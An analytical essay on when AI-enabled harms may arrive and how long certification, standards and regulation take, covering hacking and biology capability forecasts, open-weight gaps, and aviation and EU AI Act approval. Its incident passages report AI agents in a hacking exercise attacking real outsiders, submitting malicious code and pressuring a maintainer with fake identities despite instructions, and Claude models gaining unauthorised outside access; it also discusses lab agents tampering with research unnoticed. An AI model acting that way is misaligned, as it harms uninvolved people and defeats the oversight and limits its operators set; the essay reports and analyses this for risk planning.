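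Software is the clearest case of deep adoption in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI has changed the whole organisation's output, not just its staff's habits.

Programmers can test code and undo mistakes easily, and the other users in these surveys mostly want advice or drafts. None of the figures covers AI that controls a power line or a ventilator, so user counts are weak evidence of how soon AI will control such equipment. The two camps disagree less about this than their reputations suggest. In the joint article, they all thought it possible that AI would still be too unreliable in 2029 for settings that demand high assurance.

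### Harms that no institution has to let in

Adoption is slow in safety-critical work because errors have serious consequences for the user, and criminals face almost none of them. An AI that fails 99 times out of 100 is useless in a hospital, but a gang that uses one to attempt break-ins on 1,000 targets gets into about ten. Criminals still have to learn to use new software, so $D$ isn't exactly zero, but they have no regulator or purchasing committee to satisfy.

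Developers' control over their models limits misuse, but that control fails if somebody steals the weights or publishes an equally capable model. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, found that filtering the training data of openly released protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on keeping models scarce. Even these leading advocates of the slow-adoption view, then, don't count on slow adoption to protect against misuse.

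AI that works inside its developer's own laboratory faces even less delay, since the company doesn't need to sell or license anything first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. An agent can also do harm while evaluators are still testing it.

This nearly happened in July 2026. AISI had set AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. As usual when measuring what models can do, it left their internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused,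 and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. The project had no part in the exercise, and its maintainers hadn't given the agent access to anything. The agent needed only a difficult task and an internet connection, both supplied by one research team.

The conditions were unusually permissive, and the companies don't sell the models in that form. AISI had also misconfigured some of the runs, so that the exercise appeared to have no permitted solution. More fundamentally, the agent may have taken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, as it sometimes stated in its reasoning. In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on what had gone wrong with the model's behaviour. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested the explanation by replaying the episode in a simulation.

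The researchers edited the model's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would cause harm. A mistaken belief about the setting therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the replays were themselves simulations and some models may have noticed this.

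Such episodes are rare, but the number of runs is very large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all after a misconfiguration had connected a test to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in these and other recent cases was a lack of monitoring. But AISI's security staff noticed the July attack within days, so it was not the undetected sabotage that a laboratory gatekeeper is meant to stop.

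### Harms that need an institution's consent

For blackouts caused by a grid's own AI, the delays to safe and dangerous AI largely cancel out, because a cautious operator is slow to connect any AI to the switches, verified or not. But the verified controller needs a world model of each network, which a rival product without a proof can skip. If modelling takes two years, the verified controller is two years behind its rival. A regulator can close the gap by refusing to let unverified AI control the grid, much as aviation regulators have held AI to their existing safety standards.

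Vehicles are similar wherever the law requires a licence. Hospitals are harder to classify, because equipment must be approved and purchased while a doctor's private use of a chatbot doesn't go through either step. The same hospital can have equipment that is decades behind and doctors who use up-to-date chatbots.

Whether slow adoption will hold back dangerous AI is least certain for weapons. The AI Futures Project names the armed forces among the most important early adopters, and cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. Signing these contracts doesn't mean the department has decided to let the companies' models choose targets. But an army that fears its rival may accept an unverified weapon sooner than a civilian regulator would accept an unverified grid controller.

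| Harm | What the danger has to wait for | How far the lags cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals break into hospitals, banks and power companies | Attackers obtain a capable model without working safeguards | Hardly at all |
| Somebody makes a weapon with synthetic DNA | The same, plus the laboratory work | Hardly at all; the laboratory work buys some time |
| AI agents tamper with research inside a laboratory | The developer gives its agents access | Not at all, though the tool may spread quickly because the developer is also the buyer |
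| A grid's own AI causes a blackout | The operator connects it to the switches | Mostly; the time needed to model each network remains |
| AI-driven vehicles crash | Licences and the building of fleets | Mostly, where the law requires a licence |
| AI harms hospital patients | Approval and purchase of equipment; nothing if a doctor consults a chatbot privately | Mostly for equipment, not at all for private use |
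| AI-run weapons attack the wrong people | An armed force gives AI control of them | Uncertain, because rivalry may hurry the unverified weapon |

When an institution is slow to adopt new tools, it delays its own defenses but not outside attackers. If a hospital takes eight years to install a firewall and the dangerous AI appears in January 2036, researchers have to finish the firewall by January 2028. If a safe grid controller takes only two years longer to adopt than its unverified rival, they have until January 2034 to finish it.

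## Putting dates on the deadline

January 2036 was only an example. The evidence available by late 2026 was enough to put rough dates on the real events, most of which come much sooner. AI models already have some of the dangerous abilities, so for those the relevant date is when people outside the laboratories can use them freely. Nobody has yet built general AI or fully automated AI research, so their dates have to come from forecasts.

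### Abilities that models already have

The biology thresholds came first. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make a biological or similar weapon. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, also as a precaution. Neither company had shown that its model could provide that much help. The dates mark when the developers stopped being sure that their models were harmless, which may be well before the models became dangerous.

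The evidence on hacking is firmer. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a notable jump in hacking ability with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British testers at AISI, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack in one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

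Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates exploiting known flaws from finding flaws, two skills that the announcement had combined. On an index Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks of exploiting known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to look for them. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

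This doubt matters less than it seems for dating the firewall's deadline. Even if earlier models were already good at finding flaws, Mythos Preview added the ability to exploit them, so April 2026 is a reasonable date for a model that can do both. OpenAI has since rated Astra at its Critical level, which describes much the same ability.

The threshold for automated AI research is harder to date. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of one Anthropic report. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November.

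The measurement is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's figure is about two, but that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of it.

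### From a restricted model to a free download

A company can restrict its own model, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet. If a leading laboratory reaches an ability at time $T$, and models with downloadable weights (*open-weight* models) reach it after a further gap $G$, then

$$E \le T + G$$

for any harm that needs only the model. The event may come sooner if somebody steals the weights or gets past the safeguards.

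*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates $G$ for each major open-weight model by counting the days between its release and the first day the public could use a proprietary model with an equal score. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the smallest recent gap. Moonshot promised on its Kimi blog in October to publish the weights by 4 November, and when it did, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the intervening 29 days.

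Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the gap in real use. The gap shows little sign of closing soon. In *Prediction*, Dborin expected an open-weight model to reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day the best one was three months behind.

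The gap may be longer for a specific dangerous skill than for general ability. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The Next Web reported that removing cyberattack material from the training data had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent, so even the weakened model was a large advance. Users might restore some of the lost ability with further training. Another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, has turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That requires less skill than finding an unknown flaw, but it already shortens the time defenders have to install a fix.

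These numbers give a deadline for the firewall. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April 2026, so a leading model on trend would have matched it around November. Adding Epoch AI's four-month gap gives March 2027 for an open-weight model, and the ten-month gap on private tests gives September 2027. For biology, the same calculation starts from May 2025 and gives September 2025 to March 2026. If Opus 4 really had the ability that Anthropic couldn't rule out, the DNA gatekeeper's deadline has already passed.

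### What the forecasts are built on

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known input to forecasts of general AI and automated research. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of software tasks, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time $t$ is

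$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon. A five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for five hours on anything.

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which makes it 3.3 times longer each year. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon was growing tenfold each year, but predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's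 *February 2026 progress report* noted that the strongest models could do nearly all of even the revised tasks, so the measure is nearing its limit.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, not only software ones, into one score. Equal steps on it correspond roughly to equal multiples of the computing power used in training. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set its forecasting model to a score of 161, rising by 15 points a year. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That 13-point difference is most of a year's expected progress in three months, though one release may exaggerate the pace.

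The AI Futures Project gives most weight to a third input, *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift today is $u$, the excess doubles every $d$ months, and full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of $U$, the wait in months is

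$$d \,\log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used $u = 2$, $d = 5$ and $U = 20$ in August, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months moves the date to November 2027, while an uplift of only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, moves it to May 2029. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold uplift in April, but people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its own study underestimated the uplift.

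### Forecasts of automated research and general AI

The forecasts below differ in what they predict as well as in when.

| Forecaster | What arrives | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | *Superhuman AI Researcher:* a company would rather have it than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method |
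| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | *Top-Expert-Dominating AI:* better than top experts at virtually all tasks, so that it can automate all white-collar work | Around the end of 2027 | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2028; a little under 50 per cent in 2027 | Would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 |
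| Sam Altman of OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a company goal | He said that OpenAI might fail to meet it |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None given |
| Forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, 2025 | General AI, by each site's own definition | 2031 | Most likely single date at the end of 2027 |
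| AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 10 per cent by 2027 |

The survey's date is late partly because its definition includes physical work. A deliberate pause would push back Lifland and colleagues' dates, and Anthropic's recent delay of its next training run would push them back slightly.

Their forecast also depends heavily on one report. They derived a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI from METR's estimates for Anthropic. (If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a log scale, the speed-up is $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$.) Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that high by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched it, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Extending the recent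 trend in *research taste*, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of uplift gave mid-2028. All of these dates could be too early if METR's lower figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth.

Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He advises equally against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

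### Stand-ins for decisive deployment

Nobody publishes a direct forecast of the first decisive deployment. Forecasting sites need questions that someone can settle afterwards, and nobody could settle a question about sabotage that went unnoticed. The date also depends on when a company decides to give its agents more access, which benchmark trends don't predict.

Mowshowitz lists several timeline dates that people mix up, and two of them help set the deadline. One is when AI has taken over AI research and people are "functionally out of the loop". By then agents would certainly have the access that sabotage requires, so a forecast of automated research gives the latest possible deadline for the laboratory gatekeeper. The other is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome and a newly finished gatekeeper would be useless. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely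 but realistic that humanity will pass that point in 2027.

The laboratory deadline therefore falls before both. If METR is right, Anthropic's agents already do enough research to account for most of its acceleration, so they largely have the access. It is still uncertain whether they could tamper with a later model without anybody noticing. In the test incidents of 2026, agents were willing to break rules, but people eventually caught them.

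### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous two years with what happened. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but he still expected AI to score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September. Professional forecasters with the best records in geopolitics were further off than the AI experts.

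Company heads were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Altman set his goal about 29 months ahead, and applying the same ratio gives a date between March 2028 and early 2033. However, a rule drawn from short forecasts may not hold for longer ones.

The scenario *AI 2027* did better than most. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it predicted. It underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion annualised for the leading AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. It also wrongly expected China to merge its main AI projects by mid-2026. The group's forecasts have since swung in both directions. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and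 by November the group expected the harder milestone of automated research in 2027. A planner who had based a deadline on any one of these forecasts would have had to move it by a year or more within months.

Dalrymple, who designed guaranteed-safe AI's largest public programme, underestimated AI progress, as most forecasters did. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. ARIA dropped a competition to fund a team that would build specialised AI for writing proofs, because he now expected ordinary models to learn most of the necessary skills by themselves.

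Forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This suggests moving forecasts of what a model can do somewhat earlier, especially those made before 2026, but not forecasts of what institutions will do with it. The correction should be small for the newest forecasts, whose makers have already learned from past errors.

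### Early, middle and late dates

The table below gives early, middle and late dates, by which the event has roughly a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, respectively. These are judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume no deliberate slowdown.

The early date for hacking is when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and the late date allows for the possibility that open-weight developers keep removing hacking skill from their models. The middle date for biology assumes that the leading models of 2026 have the ability that companies could not rule out in 2025, and the late date assumes that a lack of practical laboratory skill holds novices back for longer. The late date for automated research is near the edge of what Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought plausible in August, when he gave even fully automated coding a 20 per cent chance of arriving after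 January 2035. The late date for general AI is slightly earlier than the one in the 2023 survey, because AI has since progressed faster than the respondents expected.

A grid company doesn't need a row, because it decides for itself when to connect an AI to the switches.

| Event | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can freely use a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws unaided | November 2026 | Spring 2027 | 2029 |
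| People with basic training can freely use a model that helps them make a biological weapon | Late 2025 | 2027 | 2031 |
| Laboratory agents have the access and skill to tamper with later models unnoticed | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
| AI automates AI research completely | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 | 2035 |
| General AI does virtually all intellectual work as well as top experts | Late 2027 | 2030 | 2045 |

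## How long certification, standards and regulation take

Several of those dates are less than two years away. The adoption lag starts with approval, which can take longer than that on its own. "Approval" covers four processes that people often run together:

- Lawmakers pass a *law* that obliges somebody to use a safe system.
- Engineers write a *standard*, which spells out what evidence of safety counts.
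- A developer *qualifies* the tool that produced the evidence, by showing that it is dependable enough for its output to replace human checks.
- An authority *certifies* one product, such as the controller for one company's grid.

The durations often add up because each process needs the result of another. A certifier can't assess a grid controller against a standard that nobody has written, and a developer can't qualify a proof checker without knowing what kind of proof the standard accepts. If the standard takes five years and certification takes two, the controller is ready for sale after seven. Authorities can sometimes shorten the wait by agreeing on criteria with a single applicant, but every applicant then has to negotiate its own.

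Some tools avoid most of this process. Unlike a maker of aircraft controls or medical devices, a firewall company can sell its product in most countries today without asking a regulator first, although its customers may want a certificate.

### What a proof earns in civil aviation

The whole sequence can be seen in aviation, where regulators have formally accepted mathematical proof as evidence for more than a decade. Approval of a new aircraft type in the United States has up to eight phases, and software is only one part of it (Sovero 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). RTCA, an American standards body, published the current software standard, DO-178C, in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-12C.

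Engineers give each piece of aircraft software a level from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. They turn general requirements into detailed ones, then into source code, and then into the executable code that runs on the aircraft. At each step they have to show that the result meets the requirements set by the step before. Traditionally they review the documents and test the executable code, and for the more critical levels they also measure whether the tests exercised all the code's structure. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, put the cost of verification at up to seven times that of the other development work. They also wrote that, since the previous version of the standard came out in 1992, nobody had traced a death to software that implemented its requirements wrongly.

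DO-333, a supplement that RTCA published with DO-178C, lets a proof replace some of this work. The method has to be *sound*, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the draft in 2010:

| What the developer has to show | What a proof can replace | What people still have to do |
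|---|---|---|
| Detailed requirements follow from general ones | Review of the documents | Check that the formal statement is faithful to the requirement in ordinary language |
| Source code meets the detailed requirements | Review of the code and, if the compiler preserves the result, tests of single functions | Justify every assumption, such as the range of a sensor's readings |
| Executable code works on the aircraft's computer | Some tests, such as those for memory use and longest running time | Test the code on the real hardware |
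| The checking was thorough | Measurement of how much code the tests exercised | Show that the requirements are complete, look for unintended flows of data, and search for code that serves no requirement |

Brown and colleagues expected that testing would "always remain mandatory" for executable code. Airbus replaced tests of single functions with proofs for parts of the critical software on three aircraft, but it still tested how the functions worked together, how they behaved on the hardware and whether they ran on time. Airbus wrote its general requirements in ordinary language, so it had no formal statement to prove at that level. Moy and Ledinot, writing with an Airbus engineer, nevertheless reported that proof took less effort overall, largely because it made maintenance easier.

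*Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* describes a project by the firm D-RisQ to verify executable code automatically, because the amount of testing that unmanned systems would need seemed untenable. Industry took time to understand the detailed rules for such proofs. Nine years after DO-333 came out, the Forum for Aeronautical Software was still answering a question from industry about which objectives applied, in *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020).

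If grid regulators adopted similar rules, a proof could replace much of the testing of a controller's logic. The company would still have to show that the world model matches its network and to test the finished controller on its own computers.

### Qualifying the tool that made the proof

A fault in a proof program could yield a false proof, so developers who rely on one have to qualify it under another RTCA document, DO-330, which has five levels of strictness. A program that generates level A code needs the strictest, because its mistakes can end up in the aircraft. A proof tool that replaces other checks on the same code needs only the fourth strictest, because it can miss an error but can't introduce one.

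Qualifying a verification tool is a lot of work for a research group. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool of that name, lists as requirements a document defining what the tool does and doesn't cover, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling faults, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's abilities may need to be qualified again. Somebody also has to maintain the qualified version for as long as the product it helped verify lasts, which can be decades.

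According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, formal tools had rarely gone through qualification before the agency commissioned trial runs. Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a program that checks a property against all possible behaviours of a model. In a second NASA study in the same period, Kestrel Technology did the same for two other tools. Two years is only a rough guide to how long a real qualification takes, because the teams also had general research to do but didn't have to satisfy a certification authority.

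Rockwell Collins also looked into qualifying a small program that checks proof certificates instead of the large one that finds the proofs. Guaranteed-safe AI relies on the same split between finding proofs and checking them. A gatekeeper, however, checks certificates while the system is running, so its checker is part of the product. Under aviation's rules, the checker would need certification at the level set by the product's risks, which can be much harder than qualifying a tool.

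Writing the rules took longer than any of this. The 1992 version of the software standard briefly mentioned formal methods as a possible alternative. A joint committee began revising the standard in about 2006 and published the result in December 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, recognised it 19 months later in *AC 20-115C* (2013), about seven years after the revision began and 21 years after the standard first mentioned formal methods. Airbus used proofs in the meantime, but only by working out an alternative with the authorities.

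### The machine-learning standard

DO-178C assumes that people write the requirements and can trace them to lines of code, but nobody can trace a requirement to an individual weight in a neural network. Measuring code coverage doesn't help either, because a single test can exercise every neuron and score 100 per cent, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

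In 2019, EUROCAE and the American body SAE International set up a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. When *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) came out in June 2024, the standard was due in the second quarter of 2025. By mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for 31 December 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The target date had slipped by about 18 months in the 28 months since June 2024.

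The SAE committee has to build a consensus among manufacturers and regulators. A ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned the next one for March 2026.

The first edition will also leave out most of what an advanced AI tool needs. The August 2025 draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. The committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. It left reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to train today's leading models, to a second edition. EUROCAE expects a paper on the gaps in that area in June 2027.

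Some certification continues while the committee works. The FAA learns from individual projects and negotiates the evidence for each one. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on a method of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot can ignore the advice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prefers to publish guidance first, though it has also applied special conditions to early projects. In September 2026, EASA was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the two authorities don't converge, manufacturers may have to do the certification work twice.

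A gatekeeper could be easier to certify than the AI behind it. It is ordinary software with explicit requirements, so in aviation its developer could use DO-178C and DO-333 now. Certification of the AI is less certain. EASA won't treat a machine-learning component as less critical just because it is part of a larger system, and it won't yet accept one at level A or B. The developer would have to persuade EASA that, with the gatekeeper in place, no proposal from the AI could cause serious harm.

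### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act depends on unfinished standards. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it was enacted in July 2024. It gives the makers of "high-risk" systems broad duties, such as managing risks and allowing human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Companies can also comply without one, but they have to work out for themselves what would convince the authorities.

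The Commission tried to overlap the two processes. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, it requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI, came out in October 2026, three years and five months after the request. The rest are still in development, and the Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini.

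In mid-2026 the Council and Parliament postponed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the missing standards as one reason. For high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, including safety components in the electricity supply, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and the postponement leaves them largely in place.

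The Act would do little to bring guaranteed-safe tools into use even if it were on schedule. It doesn't require a proof or a numerical limit on the chance of harm. The maker of an AI safety component for a power grid may assess its own compliance without an outside certifier. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. An operator could therefore install an unverified controller in November 2027 and keep using it. Lawmakers who wanted to require proofs would have to amend the Act, and the standards bodies would then have to define an acceptable proof.

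### American state laws and British policy

American states have passed less demanding rules and put them into force sooner. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared and a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which they can do without waiting for a technical standard.

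Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits don't start until 2028, though some delay is hard to avoid because auditors need criteria and trained staff. Neither state requires developers to prove anything about how their models behave.

Britain is still working out who should audit AI systems. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) proposed a group of professional and standards bodies that would draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need. Professional certification for assessors could follow later, and certifying the systems themselves would be a further step. The House of Commons business committee addressed AI policy in its report *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026, so the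 arrangements may change again.

### Waiting that extra staff cannot shorten

A developer with more engineers or better AI can write a certification plan, find a proof or answer comments faster, but some waits have a fixed length, most clearly consultations. EASA allowed ten weeks for comments on its latest proposed guidance on AI, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) ran from 1 August to the middle of September. Consultation is a short part of the process, though. ED-324 has been in preparation for about seven years, and its public consultation took six weeks. Most of the rest went on drafting and reaching agreement. Extra staff can draft faster, but the companies and regulators involved still have to be willing to agree.

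Operating experience can take much longer. Suppose that a device fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Testers who see no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$ once this chance has fallen to 5 per cent, which gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours would take one device 34 years of running. A hundred devices would take four months, so spending more on devices shortens the test. For a failure that would destroy an airliner, regulators look for a rate of about one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that would take a thousand aircraft about 340 years of nonstop flying. Flight testing on that scale is impossible, so aviation relies on evidence about how engineers designed and checked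 the software. This limit on testing is also the best argument for a proof.

A proof doesn't remove the wait entirely, because somebody has to compare the world model with reality. A country may have only one national grid, so engineers can't test many copies at once, and they can't check the model's predictions for a cold winter until one happens. Similarly, if a regulator wants to know how many patients are alive a year after treatment, the trial has to follow every patient for a year. Adding hospitals speeds up enrollment but doesn't shorten that year.

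The split limits how far AI can speed up approval. If a process consists of $W$ years of fixed waiting and $N$ years of work, and AI makes the work $k$ times faster, the process takes

$$W + \frac{N}{k}.$$

If a process takes two years of waiting and three years of work, doing the work ten times faster cuts the total from five years to 2.3 years. Another tenfold speed-up saves only about three months.

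### Why an update can reopen an approval

An approval covers the version the authority examined. In aviation, an applicant can often reuse approved software unchanged under its original approval. If the applicant modifies it, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for a change impact analysis, which identifies what the change could affect and how much verification the developer has to repeat. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, certification doesn't automatically carry over when a manufacturer changes the hardware or software that runs a trained model. The manufacturer has to work out which parts of the certification case to reassess. The AI Act likewise requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but a system that keeps learning doesn't need one for changes its maker specified at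 the first assessment.

Machine learning makes the effects of a change harder to isolate. A programmer who rewrites one function can often show that the others don't depend on it. Retraining a network may alter every weight, so much of the earlier evidence may no longer apply. Leading AI developers replace their models every few months. If approval took two years, the developer would already have replaced the model by the time it was approved.

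The gatekeeper design avoids part of this problem. Because it doesn't depend on the AI being trustworthy, an operator can swap the AI for a newer one without changing the proof checker or the safety specification. But the world model has to change whenever the network does, and each change requires new proofs. If the regulator approved a particular proof, every new one needs another decision. If it approved the checker and the method for building world models, a new certificate could pass in minutes, though the engineers would still need measurements to support the revised model. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to approve an AI for a limited period would put such reviews on a schedule.

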